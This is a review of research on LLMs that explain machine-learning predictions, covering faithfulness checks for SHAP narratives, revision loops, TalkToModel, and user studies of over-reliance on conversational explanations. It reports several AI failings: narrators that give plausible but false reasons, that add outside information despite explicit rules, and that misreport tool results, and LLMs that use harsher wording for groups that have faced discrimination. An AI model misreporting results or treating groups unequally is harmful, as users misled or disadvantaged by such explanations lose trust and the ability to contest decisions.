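Narrative A scores full marks, but the program checked only part of it. The SHAP table doesn't show why a low income lowered the score, so the program cannot check the clause "since it leaves little to spare for repayments". If the sentence instead ended "since people on low incomes often conceal their debts", A would still match the table on rank, sign and value. The false claim in the earlier loan story, that a typical income might have made up for the poor credit history, would also pass because, although it is about the explained model, it does not state a rank, sign or value.

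*How good is my story?* treats such reasons as assumptions and extracts them separately. The researchers tried to score the assumptions by perplexity, since an unreasonable sentence should be harder for a language model to predict. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 extracted assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity fell for only five.

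The measure did much worse on the narratives from reversed tables. These should have contained stranger assumptions and so had higher perplexity, but the average perplexity fell for two of the four LLMs. The team suggests that when an LLM has to justify an odd claim, it uses the most plausible wording it can find. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only how plausible a reason is.

### Sending errors back to the narrator

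A check that locates an error can also help to correct it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used the extraction method in a revision loop. An evaluator extracts the claims and reports which features have errors. A critic can then add the correct rank, sign or value from the SHAP table and advise the narrator how to revise. Another LLM, the coherence agent, can suggest improvements to the prose. The narrator rewrites the text, and the evaluator checks it again.

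They tested five combinations of these parts with five LLMs on 100 predictions about students, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. Every test began with the same 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model. He and Martens chose the least accurate of four batches to leave room for improvement, so the gains are probably larger than a user would see with better first drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in about 30 of the 100. After two revisions, the evaluators reported this many faulty narratives:

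| LLM | Evaluator only | LLM critic | Rule-based critic | LLM critic + coherence agent | Rule-based critic + coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

The best combination reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Claude and GPT-5 did well with only a report of the error, apparently because they could find the right figure in the original prompt. The other three models needed the critic's directions. A simple program did the critic's job about as well as an LLM.

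The coherence agent undid much of the improvement. It would suggest grouping similar features, which changed their apparent importance, or reversing the direction of a feature's influence to match common sense. He and Martens had expected it to reduce accuracy somewhat. A narrative that reads smoothly and fits common sense can match the SHAP values less closely than the draft it replaced.

The evaluator that guided the revisions also produced the final counts. He and Martens read the narratives it still marked as faulty and found some arguably correct. One narrative described one feature's effect as "slight" and the next feature's as "minor", and the evaluator misjudged which was larger. They did not check the narratives that passed, relying on the earlier test in which GPT-4o did the extraction and none of the 60 faulty narratives passed. Most of their own experiments used other LLMs for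 extraction. The true number of errors could therefore be lower or higher than the table shows.

Taking a majority vote among five evaluators reduced Claude's best result from 3 to 1. But it raised DeepSeek's from 5 to 9, because DeepSeek handled these ambiguous cases best and the other evaluators outvoted it. Allowing up to nine revisions instead of two made little difference for most of the LLMs.

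### Adapting the text to different readers

A patient and a data scientist may need different accounts of the same prediction. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, which writes separate narratives for patients, clinicians and data scientists. All three start from the same fixed record of the prediction and its SHAP values. One LLM plans the explanation, another writes it, and a reviewer can send it back at most twice.

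Besides looking for numerical errors, the reviewer checks that the text describes the model's behaviour and doesn't present an attribution as a diagnosis or a cause. This covers some of the claims that extraction leaves out, but the reviewer has no reference data for it and relies on an LLM's judgement. In one stroke case, a patient narrative listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had given a positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had lowered the prediction. The reviewer returned the text for correction.

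Musicco and colleagues measured agreement with the SHAP values on diabetes and stroke predictions, using GPT-5.4-mini to extract the claims:

| Narrative | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt, patient (two LLMs) | 0.78–0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |

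Two of the patient scores are low partly by design. XstrAI leaves out exact measurements for patients, and it puts features they could change, such as body mass index, ahead of those they can't, such as age, which can lower the rank score. These choices don't explain why the sign score is so much lower than that of a single prompt asking for a patient narrative. Some texts may have left the direction of a feature's effect unclear, and others may have reversed it. Patients are less able than clinicians to notice either problem.

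The score also depends on how the claims are extracted. For narratives in Explingo's style, the sign score was 0.075 when a program extracted the claims by searching for fixed words and numbers, and 0.999 when GPT-5.4-mini extracted them. The program missed directions that the text expressed in ordinary language.

Three LLM judges compared narratives from 14 systems and ranked XstrAI's first for patients and clinicians and third for data scientists. LLM judges have biases, and these three agreed poorly about the clinician narratives. Musicco and colleagues also asked 15 people, five from each group, to rate XstrAI's texts on a five-point scale. Patients gave them 4.2 for understanding and 3.0 for trust, while clinicians gave them 4.7 for understanding and 4.1 for trust. The survey included no competing narratives, so it can't show that the extra planning and review produced a better explanation.

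### NEURON: explaining a risk of death in intensive care

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains the prediction to clinicians. It uses records of intensive-care stays from a large public database. The predictive model receives 18 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, along with information about the patient's conditions from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary.

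The LLM receives the main SHAP values, the patient's measurements, related SNOMED CT entries, the clinical notes and a set of published danger thresholds. A program retrieves the relevant documents and adds them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Ordinary code writes the sections that list the important features and their values, so the LLM doesn't have to copy those figures. The LLM then combines everything into an overall interpretation. In one example, it linked high blood urea and low urine output to heart and kidney failure and recommended monitoring the kidneys more closely. XstrAI's reviewer would reject a narrative that gave such treatment advice.

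Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how much of the total attribution belonged to features that the narrative mentioned:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in K}|\phi_j|}$$

*K* is the set of features with large enough SHAP values to report, and *M* is the subset that appears in the text. A loan narrative that mentioned only credit history would score 0.225 ÷ 0.400, or about 0.56. Narrative B would score 1, despite its reversed sign, because it mentions both features. NEURON averaged 0.942 on coverage and 0.718 on a stricter measure that requires each feature's name, value and direction to be correct.

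The headline result is an overall quality score of 0.807 for the narratives, against 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. The team calls this measure "human-aligned", but the ratings came from an LLM, gpt-oss:20b, and no clinicians took part in them. The score is an average of four ratings:

| Rating by the LLM judge | SHAP text | NEURON narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
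| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narratives scored higher mainly because the judge found them more useful and easier to understand. Almost none of the improvement is in faithfulness. Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the narrative 30 times from the same patient's data, so the averages show how stable the system is but give little indication of how it would perform across patients. They also report that the LLM still added outside information despite explicit rules and five sources of evidence.

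### Accurate narratives that treat groups differently

Agreement scores are usually averaged over many people, which can hide errors that mainly affect one group. Two narratives can also report the ranks and signs in the SHAP table equally correctly but differ in tone. For example, an LLM might tell a man that "credit history was the main factor" and a woman with the same record that "a damaging credit history ruined the application".

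Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such differences in their 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. The models being explained did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race, but the narrating LLM received a profile of each person. The researchers varied only the protected attribute in this profile, by stating it truthfully, leaving it out, or replacing it with another value, such as "male" for a female applicant.

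When the LLM doesn't know a person's sex, any difference between men's and women's narratives must come from the other features. If changing only the stated sex changes the narrative for the same person, the stated sex is the cause. The researchers compared the narratives' accuracy, which features they covered, and how positive or negative they sounded.

They found statistically significant differences in all four datasets, with all five LLMs and on all three kinds of measure. The differences in accuracy came from the feature values. For example, an LLM that misreports the effect of having a few years' work experience will make more mistakes about any group in which short careers are common. The protected attribute caused the differences in coverage and tone. When an LLM had access to the protected attribute, it gave less explanation or used more negative wording for groups that have faced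 discrimination or are stereotypically associated with worse outcomes.

These faults need different remedies. A more accurate LLM removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the protected attribute removed most of the other differences, but neither was enough alone. Some groups were also too small to compare reliably. The credit sample contained 98 foreign workers and only 2 other applicants. The case for checking groups separately is still strong, because people who have been refused a loan or a job may have little besides the narrative to help them contest the decision.

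### When the SHAP values mislead

All these comparisons assume the SHAP values are correct. *How good is my story?* and He and Martens both state this assumption. It can fail even in the simple loan example. Suppose credit history mattered more than income by the exact Shapley values, but the bank's software estimated the values from a small sample and returned −0.21 for income and −0.19 for credit history. A narrative that called low income the main reason for the refusal would be wrong but would still score full marks for rank, sign and value.

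Exact values can mislead as well. Each one is an average, so adding income's share back to the applicant's score does not give the score she would get with a typical income. With more features and stronger interactions, the gap between the two scores could be large enough to change a decision. A perfect agreement score would not reveal the gap, because the narrative would match a table that is itself misleading. Finding it requires running the explained model again on a copy of her record with the income changed.

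## TalkToModel and a loan assistant: answering users' questions

A loan applicant can't run the bank's model on an altered copy of her own record, but she could ask an assistant, "What if my credit history were clean?" An LLM can translate that question into a computation. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) describes a system, TalkToModel, that uses the LLM only for this translation. Ordinary software then runs the computation and fills in a prewritten template with the result. In many newer assistants, the LLM also writes the reply.

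### From a question to a query

Suppose the bank stores her application as number 17 and records every credit history as either "poor" or "typical". The LLM in TalkToModel would translate her question into a query like this:

`predict(change(filter(applications, id, 17), credit_history, typical, set))`

The query runs from the innermost operation outward. `filter` selects her application, `change` makes a copy with a typical credit history, and `predict` applies the bank's model to the copy. The LLM has to work out that "my" means application 17. If she has already asked about her application, another operation can retrieve the earlier filter. The LLM also has to match "clean" to one of the two categories in the bank's data.

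A grammar, or set of rules for forming valid queries, limits what the LLM can write. It contains 24 operations and the dataset's feature names and categories. As the LLM writes each part of the query, a program gives zero probability to any continuation that would break the rules, so the LLM can't refer to a feature that the bank doesn't record. It can still write a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked, for example by changing the applicant's income instead of her credit history.

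The execution engine then runs the query. With a typical credit history, the applicant would score 0.45 and the bank would lend. Her SHAP values could only have approximated that score. TalkToModel puts the result into a template that also repeats the conditions, such as "with credit history set to typical", so she would have a chance to notice if the LLM had changed her income by mistake.

If she asks "Why was I refused?", the engine has to choose an attribution method. It computes Kernel SHAP values and four versions of LIME, then disturbs the features that each one ranks highest. For a set of features marked by *m*, it measures the average change in the model's output *f*:

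$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\right|$$

Here *x* is the original input, each ε is a small random disturbance, and ⊙ restricts the disturbance to the marked features. The engine computes this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the results. It normally uses the explanation with the highest total. In a separate test on diabetes predictions, disturbing the important features changed the output by 0.107 with this selection method and by 0.083 with SHAP alone. Some of that advantage is expected, because the selection method and the test both score an explanation higher when disturbing its top features changes the output more.

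### How often the translation was correct

To train the LLM, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates for questions and their matching queries. A program filled these with feature names and values, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 examples per dataset. For testing, the team wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to reword them. Removing poor rewordings left between 146 and about 200 questions per dataset. The LLM's translation of a question into a query counted as correct only if it matched the reference query exactly.

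| Language model and questions | Credit | Reoffending | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ten examples in the prompt, all questions | 40.0% | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| T5 Large, further trained, all questions | 63.5% | 66.4% | 76.8% |
| T5 Large, query structures seen in training | 74.6% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| T5 Large, new query structures | 44.6% | 24.1% | 51.2% |

The best model translated more than a third of the credit questions incorrectly. It did worst on questions that combined operations in ways that did not appear in its training data. Both language models are now old. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), which describes a system for explaining energy-consumption models, reports 94% accuracy with a newer LLM. That figure measures accuracy in identifying the user's intent, which may be easier than reproducing a complete query, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

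### Studies with healthcare workers and machine-learning professionals

Slack and colleagues then recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts and menus. One question asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. Participants could also answer "Could not determine".

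| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct among those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions count as wrong. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 82.2% found TalkToModel easier to use and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 53.8% of the professionals said they would be more likely to use it, although they had correctly answered every question they attempted. One wrote that they would rather look at the data themselves.

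These are large differences, but the questions suited TalkToModel. Most could be answered with a single query, while dashboard users had to find the right page and settings. Two questions about the most important features for one patient accounted for 47.4% of the healthcare workers' dashboard errors. The study shows that people can find an explanation more easily by asking for it, but nobody had to decide whether to follow a prediction, so it doesn't show whether they can tell when the model is wrong. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to understand could create a false sense of trust.

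### Letting the LLM choose tools and write the reply

A general LLM agent receives descriptions of the available tools, chooses one, supplies its inputs and reads the result. It then writes the reply in its own words. For the loan applicant, it might run the bank's model with a typical credit history, get a score of 0.45, and write: "With a typical credit history you would score 0.45, just above the required 0.42, so the bank would lend to you." It could then explain what the threshold means or answer a question that no template covers.

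*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) separates the choice of an unsuitable tool from the use of a suitable tool with wrong inputs. An agent that writes freely can also misreport a correct result. The last of these errors depends on who writes the answer:

| Error | Loan example | TalkToModel | Agent that writes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Adds up SHAP values instead of rerunning the model | Possible | Possible |
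| Wrong query or inputs | Changes income instead of credit history | Possible | Possible |
| Wrong report | Says the bank would refuse when the result was "lend" | Templates prevent it | Possible |

Systems built on newer LLMs can use templates too. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant for a heart-disease model in which the LLM chooses from twenty functions but never sees their results. The LLM writes a sentence saying what it will do, and templates display the results. This keeps patient records away from the company that runs the LLM and stops the LLM from altering results. But it also means the LLM can't interpret a result for the user or compare it with an earlier one.

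*SimXAI* (2026) instead checks whether the replies match the tools' output. They usually did, though the system could still invent information. As with narratives, even a reply that matches a tool's output can mislead if that output is misleading.

### A loan experiment with five versions of the interface

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested how people make decisions with such assistants. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, each with eleven features such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their decision. At both stages, they named the three features that had influenced them most and rated their confidence.

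The researchers chose the ten applications so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three. In a pilot study, 20 people working without the model were right about 60% of the time. Participants could therefore gain from the model's advice but had good reason not to follow it every time.

Everyone saw the model's prediction. Four of the five groups could also use these explanation methods:

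| Method | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | How changing one feature generally affects predictions |
| SHAP | How much each feature supported or opposed this prediction |
| MACE | The smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction |
| What-if tool | The prediction for an application that the participant had edited |
| Decision tree | A sequence of steps leading to the prediction |

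The control group of 61 people received no explanations. A second group of 61 used a dashboard with a tab for each of the five explanation methods. A third group, of 62, held a scripted conversation by choosing questions from buttons and menus. The fourth group, of 61, had a similar conversation that also compared the explanations with the features they had named in their first decision. The fifth group, of 61, typed questions to an agent built on GPT-4, which chose among the five methods and wrote its own replies.

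He and colleagues measured understanding with questionnaires and by comparing each participant's three features with the SHAP ranking. They measured trust with a questionnaire about the model's reliability, its predictability and the participant's general trust in it. They measured reliance by how often participants' final decisions agreed with the model and how often participants switched after initially disagreeing.

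Switching is sensible only when the model is right, so the researchers calculated two further measures. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's mistakes that they corrected when the model disagreed with them:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong decisions changed to the model's correct one}}{\text{wrong first decisions where the model was right}}$$

Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct decisions that a person kept when the model gave wrong advice:

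$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{correct decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{correct first decisions where the model was wrong}}$$

A low RSR means over-reliance, which is following the model when it is wrong.

### More agreement but no better decisions

| Average | Control | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Scripted, with own criteria | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
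| Switched after disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

All four kinds of explanation interface increased agreement with the model and reduced RSR. The LLM agent produced the lowest RSR, significantly below the control and dashboard groups but not significantly below the two scripted conversations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the agent increased over-reliance compared with a dashboard, but not that typing to an LLM was worse than choosing questions from a menu.

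RSR is based on few cases because each participant saw only three wrong predictions, and some of their own first decisions were wrong too. The overall averages for accuracy and agreement with the model provide a check. Every application had two possible answers and the model was wrong about three, so these averages can be used to calculate how many of its mistakes people avoided. Out of those three applications, the control group decided correctly on an average of about 0.9, the dashboard group on 0.45, and the LLM-agent group on 0.2.

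The control group also rejected more good advice, overruling the model on about 1.7 of the seven applications the model got right, compared with about 0.9 for the LLM-agent group. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the two groups had almost the same accuracy. No accuracy difference between any of the groups was statistically significant. Following the model every time would have given 70% accuracy, better than any group's average. The explanations made people follow the model more often without helping them tell its good advice from its bad advice.

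The LLM-agent group also did worst on the test of which features mattered, scoring significantly below the dashboard group and both scripted-conversation groups. On trust, the only significant effect was that people with a dashboard or scripted conversation found the model more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The LLM-agent group's trust ratings tended to fall between those of the control group and the other groups. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant.

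### Did the explanations create an illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an "illusion of explanatory depth", and that the LLM agent strengthened it. The term comes from research by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) explains that people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but their confidence collapses when someone asks them for a detailed explanation. Chromik and colleagues found a similar gap with AI explanations. Users felt they understood a model but predicted its decisions poorly.

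Some of the loan results fit this idea. People using the LLM agent knew less about which features mattered, yet they rated the explanations about as clear and useful as the other groups did. But He and colleagues did not test for the illusion directly, which they could have done by asking participants to rate their understanding, predict several of the model's decisions, and then rate their understanding again.

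Higher scores on the feature test went with lower RSR (a correlation of −0.297), about as strongly as higher perceived understanding did (−0.293). This is harder to explain by false confidence, because people who really knew which features mattered should then have resisted bad advice better. Knowing that credit history matters most to a model does not reveal when the model has misjudged an applicant. People who had simply adopted the model's reasons as their own may also have scored higher on the feature test.

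The LLM agent differed from the other interfaces in several ways that could have affected reliance. Its users opened an average of 3.6 partial dependence plots, compared with about 14 in the scripted conversations. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. Some asked the agent for its own opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If GPT-4's answer matched the model's prediction, they may have treated it as a second independent judgement. He et al. added the LLM-agent group in a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so that comparison is more exploratory than the others.

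### What later studies found

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on drone security, can't count as independent confirmation of this result. It reports higher agreement and lower RSR with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. But its average agreement, RAIR and RSR in the control, dashboard and conversational groups match those in He and colleagues' control, dashboard and LLM-agent groups to two decimal places. Two separate experiments on different tasks would be very unlikely to produce nine such matches.

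Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found neither benefit nor harm from an LLM assistant. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately weakened model, which, for example, predicted more rentals in high winds. Everyone could see how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also ask an LLM assistant questions, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers.

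Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the correct answers. They then made new predictions without the assistant or the help page. Their average error was 99.31 rentals, compared with 120.56 for the model, and the two groups performed about equally well. Participants identified the model's weak points about 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

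People can therefore improve on a flawed model, at least in a familiar subject. But the researchers had told them that the model was imperfect and had shown them its mistakes, whereas He and colleagues' participants had to find the mistakes themselves. Every group in the bicycle study also received explanations, so the results don't show how much people learned from the explanations and how much they already knew about cycling in the wind. Many participants made little use of the available help, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

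Other studies show that conversation can make explanations easier to use, but they provide less evidence about over-reliance. In a user study, people performed better with *SimXAI* than with a more traditional conversational agent and rated the interaction more highly. Barbu and colleagues compared their assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanation methods. Their five participants had no clear preference, and the three they interviewed all wanted a tool that combined the two. *Show Me How* (2025), a study of LLM agents that help people act on counterfactual explanations, reported a tendency towards over-reliance among novices but not among better-informed users, though it didn't measure over-reliance directly.

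### Interfaces that encourage people to question the model

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that make users weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. The loan experiment tried the first kind by comparing the explanations with each participant's own criteria, but RSR was only 0.26, against 0.23 for the ordinary scripted conversation. Stronger interventions have worked elsewhere. In a 2021 experiment cited by He and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on bad advice when the interface made them think about the explanations.

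Some evidence also comes from LLMs that answer questions directly. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people relied less on an LLM's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, and sources helped them reject wrong answers. Questions designed to make users reason about an answer also helped them notice flawed claims. These methods may also work for an assistant that explains a bank's model, but a source that supports a general statement about lending can't show that the model judged a particular applicant correctly.

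Each remedy can also do harm. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that LLMs often express the wrong degree of uncertainty, and that forcing people to think harder takes effort and can make them reject good advice. Rejecting good advice was already a problem in the loan experiment, where the control group resisted bad advice best but still had the lowest accuracy.

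*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes that LLMs should act as devil's advocates and challenge an AI system's explanations instead of only making them easier to read. Such an assistant might tell the loan applicant that her score depends heavily on her credit history and ask whether the record is correct. It would need evidence about the model's weaknesses, or it might cast doubt on good and bad predictions alike.

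TalkToModel can already supply some of that evidence. Its `mistakes` operation looks for groups of cases that the model often gets wrong. In one example conversation about a diabetes model, it found a group of 53 patients over 30 for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. A loan officer who learned that an applicant belonged to such a group would have a specific reason to question the prediction. Slack and colleagues did not test whether this information changes people's decisions.

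## In-Context Explainers: asking a language model which features mattered

TalkToModel uses a language model to translate questions, and it uses SHAP and LIME to identify which features mattered. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the features instead in *In-Context Explainers* (2023, revised 2024). They gave GPT-4 examples of the explained model's inputs and outputs, but it couldn't run the model or look inside it. The paper concludes that LLMs can explain other models about as well as established attribution methods.

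### Three prompts

The paper lists five datasets, about blood donors, criminal defendants, credit-card customers, people's incomes and applications for home-equity credit, but its detailed results cover only the first four. The team trained logistic regressions and neural networks on them. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight (its coefficient), adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. To explain one prediction, a program makes many copies of the input, adds a little random noise to every feature in each copy, and runs the model being explained on them.

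The Perturb prompt lists 16 of these copies, with letters in place of feature names, and the class the model gave each copy. It tells GPT-4 to "Think about the question" before listing the most important features in order. The Perturb+Guide prompt contains the same data but adds a procedure in which GPT-4 takes one feature at a time, rates its importance from 0 to 100, and inserts it into a running ranking, which discourages ties.

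The Explain prompt contains a few other inputs, each with the model's output and a feature ranking from a method such as LIME, followed by a new input whose features GPT-4 has to rank. It includes no altered copies of the new input.

In the first two prompts, the program can list either each copy's values or only their differences from the original. Listing the differences worked better, apparently because GPT-4 didn't have to do the subtraction itself, and the team made this the default.

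### What a linear fit recovers and what GPT-4 must infer

Suppose a bank's model uses income, credit history and existing debt, which a program renames A, B and C. A borderline applicant scores 0.43, just above the threshold of 0.42. The program makes four altered copies of her record:

| Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | New score | Change in score | Change in decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
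| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.51 | +0.08 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.41 | −0.02 | −1 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.47 | +0.04 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.33 | −0.10 | −1 |

A −1 in the last column means the decision changed from "lend" to "refuse". A linear fit to the scores recovers the model's local behaviour exactly. On average, the score rises by 0.06 when B rises and drops by 0.06 when B falls. The score therefore differs by 0.12 when B differs by 0.2, so B's weight is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.3 for A and −0.1 for C, so the ranking is B, A, C.

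GPT-4 would receive the changes in A, B and C and the last column, but not the scores. It could still infer that B matters most, because the bank refuses both copies in which B fell and approves the other two. But the prompt gives no basis for ranking A against C. Each rises in one refused copy and falls in the other, so even a linear fit to the decisions would give both a weight of zero. Sixteen copies would help, though a yes-or-no decision contains less information than a score. LIME normally fits the model's probabilities, so it can get more information than GPT-4 from the same number of copies.

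GPT-4's replies describe a search for patterns rather than a regression. One reply, about a blood donor, reported that the output tended to be 0 when A rose and 1 when A fell, with the opposite pattern for C and no clear pattern for B or D. It correctly ranked the features A, C, B, D. Another reply rated A, B and C as strongly influential and listed them alphabetically, although C mattered more than B.

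### Four measures of a ranking

For logistic regression, the researchers compared GPT-4's ranking with the order of the model's coefficients. Feature agreement (FA) is the share of the top *k* features that the two rankings have in common. Rank agreement (RA) also requires each feature to be in the same position. If GPT-4 answered B, C, A in the loan example, its FA for the top three would be 1 and its RA would be ⅓.

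A neural network has no single list of coefficients to compare with, so the other two measures test a ranking by running the model again:

$$\text{PGI}=\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{top}})|\qquad \text{PGU}=\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{rest}})|$$

Both measures add random noise to some of the features and average the change in the model's output *f*. TalkToModel does the same when it chooses between attribution methods. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds the noise to the top *k* features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds it to the rest. A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. In the loan example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, naming B as the top feature would give a PGI of 0.048 and a PGU of 0.025, while naming A would give a PGI of 0.024 and a PGU of 0.049.

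### Results on tabular data

LIME almost perfectly recovered the order of the coefficients, using 1,000 altered copies for each prediction. GPT-4 did not come close on logistic regression, even with the guided prompt. These are the rank-agreement scores, combined over the top one, two and three features:

| Dataset | Number of features | LIME | GPT-4, Perturb+Guide | SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
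| Blood donors | 4 | 1.000 | 0.742 | 0.556 | 0.232 |
| Defendants | 6 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.127 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 0.985 | 0.594 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| Incomes | 13 | 0.953 | 0.622 | 0.150 | 0.053 |

GPT-4 scored higher than SHAP on all four datasets, but the comparison is unfair to SHAP because it scores explanations against the model's coefficients, which are the same for everyone. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by how far a person's value is from the reference, so a feature with a large coefficient can have a SHAP value of zero for someone whose value is typical. SHAP scored low mostly because it measures something different from the coefficients. PGI and PGU are similarly biased toward methods that measure sensitivity to small changes.

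In the defendants data, two features had almost identical coefficients, and GPT-4 tended to rank them alphabetically. With the plain Perturb prompt, it named the right top feature only 1.1% of the time, compared with 13% for a random ranking. The guided prompt raised this to 26.9%. The paper's first version, *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (2023), reported that LLMs identified the most important feature with 72.19% accuracy on average, but accuracy varied widely between datasets. In the revised results, the Perturb prompt's accuracy ranges from 1.1% on the defendants data to 100% on the credit-card data.

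The claim of parity holds up better for neural networks. This table gives the PGI when each method names a single feature in a three-layer network:

| Dataset | LIME | GPT-4, Perturb | GPT-4, Perturb+Guide | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| Defendants | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.062 |
| Credit cards | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.155 | 0.033 |
| Incomes | 0.225 | 0.160 | 0.179 | 0.031 |

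On the first three datasets, the differences between GPT-4 and LIME could be due to chance. On the income data, which has the most features of the four, GPT-4 is clearly behind LIME, and by more than on any other dataset. Kroeger and colleagues nonetheless suggest that LLMs may suit datasets with more features, because GPT-4's advantage over SHAP, a random ranking and one gradient method was greater on those datasets. With the Perturb prompt, GPT-4 also failed to give a usable answer for 18% of the income predictions from logistic regression, and the published standard errors suggest that the averages leave those cases out.

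### How the program chose the 16 copies

For each prediction, the program made 10,000 altered copies of the input and chose 16 for the prompt. It picked those about which the explained model was most confident, balancing the two classes where possible. Measuring this confidence required running the model on all 10,000 copies. Full LIME needed 1,000 runs and SHAP used 500 samples, so the GPT-4 method ran the explained model the most, and it also required an LLM call.

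The selection also reveals part of the answer, because a model is most confident about copies in which its most heavily weighted features have changed a lot. In the correct blood-donor example, the average size of the change across the 16 copies was 0.29 for A, 0.17 for C, 0.10 for B and 0.08 for D. Unselected noise would have averaged about 0.08 for every feature. Sorting the features by average change gives the correct ranking, A, C, B, D, without using the model's outputs.

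GPT-4 sometimes used this clue. In one reply about incomes, it chose D, C, A, E and F because they "often have larger changes". In another, it wrote that the data did not support any firm answer, then guessed from the size of the changes. Both replies correctly put D first. D had changed by more than twice the noise's standard deviation in every copy the paper prints for those two cases.

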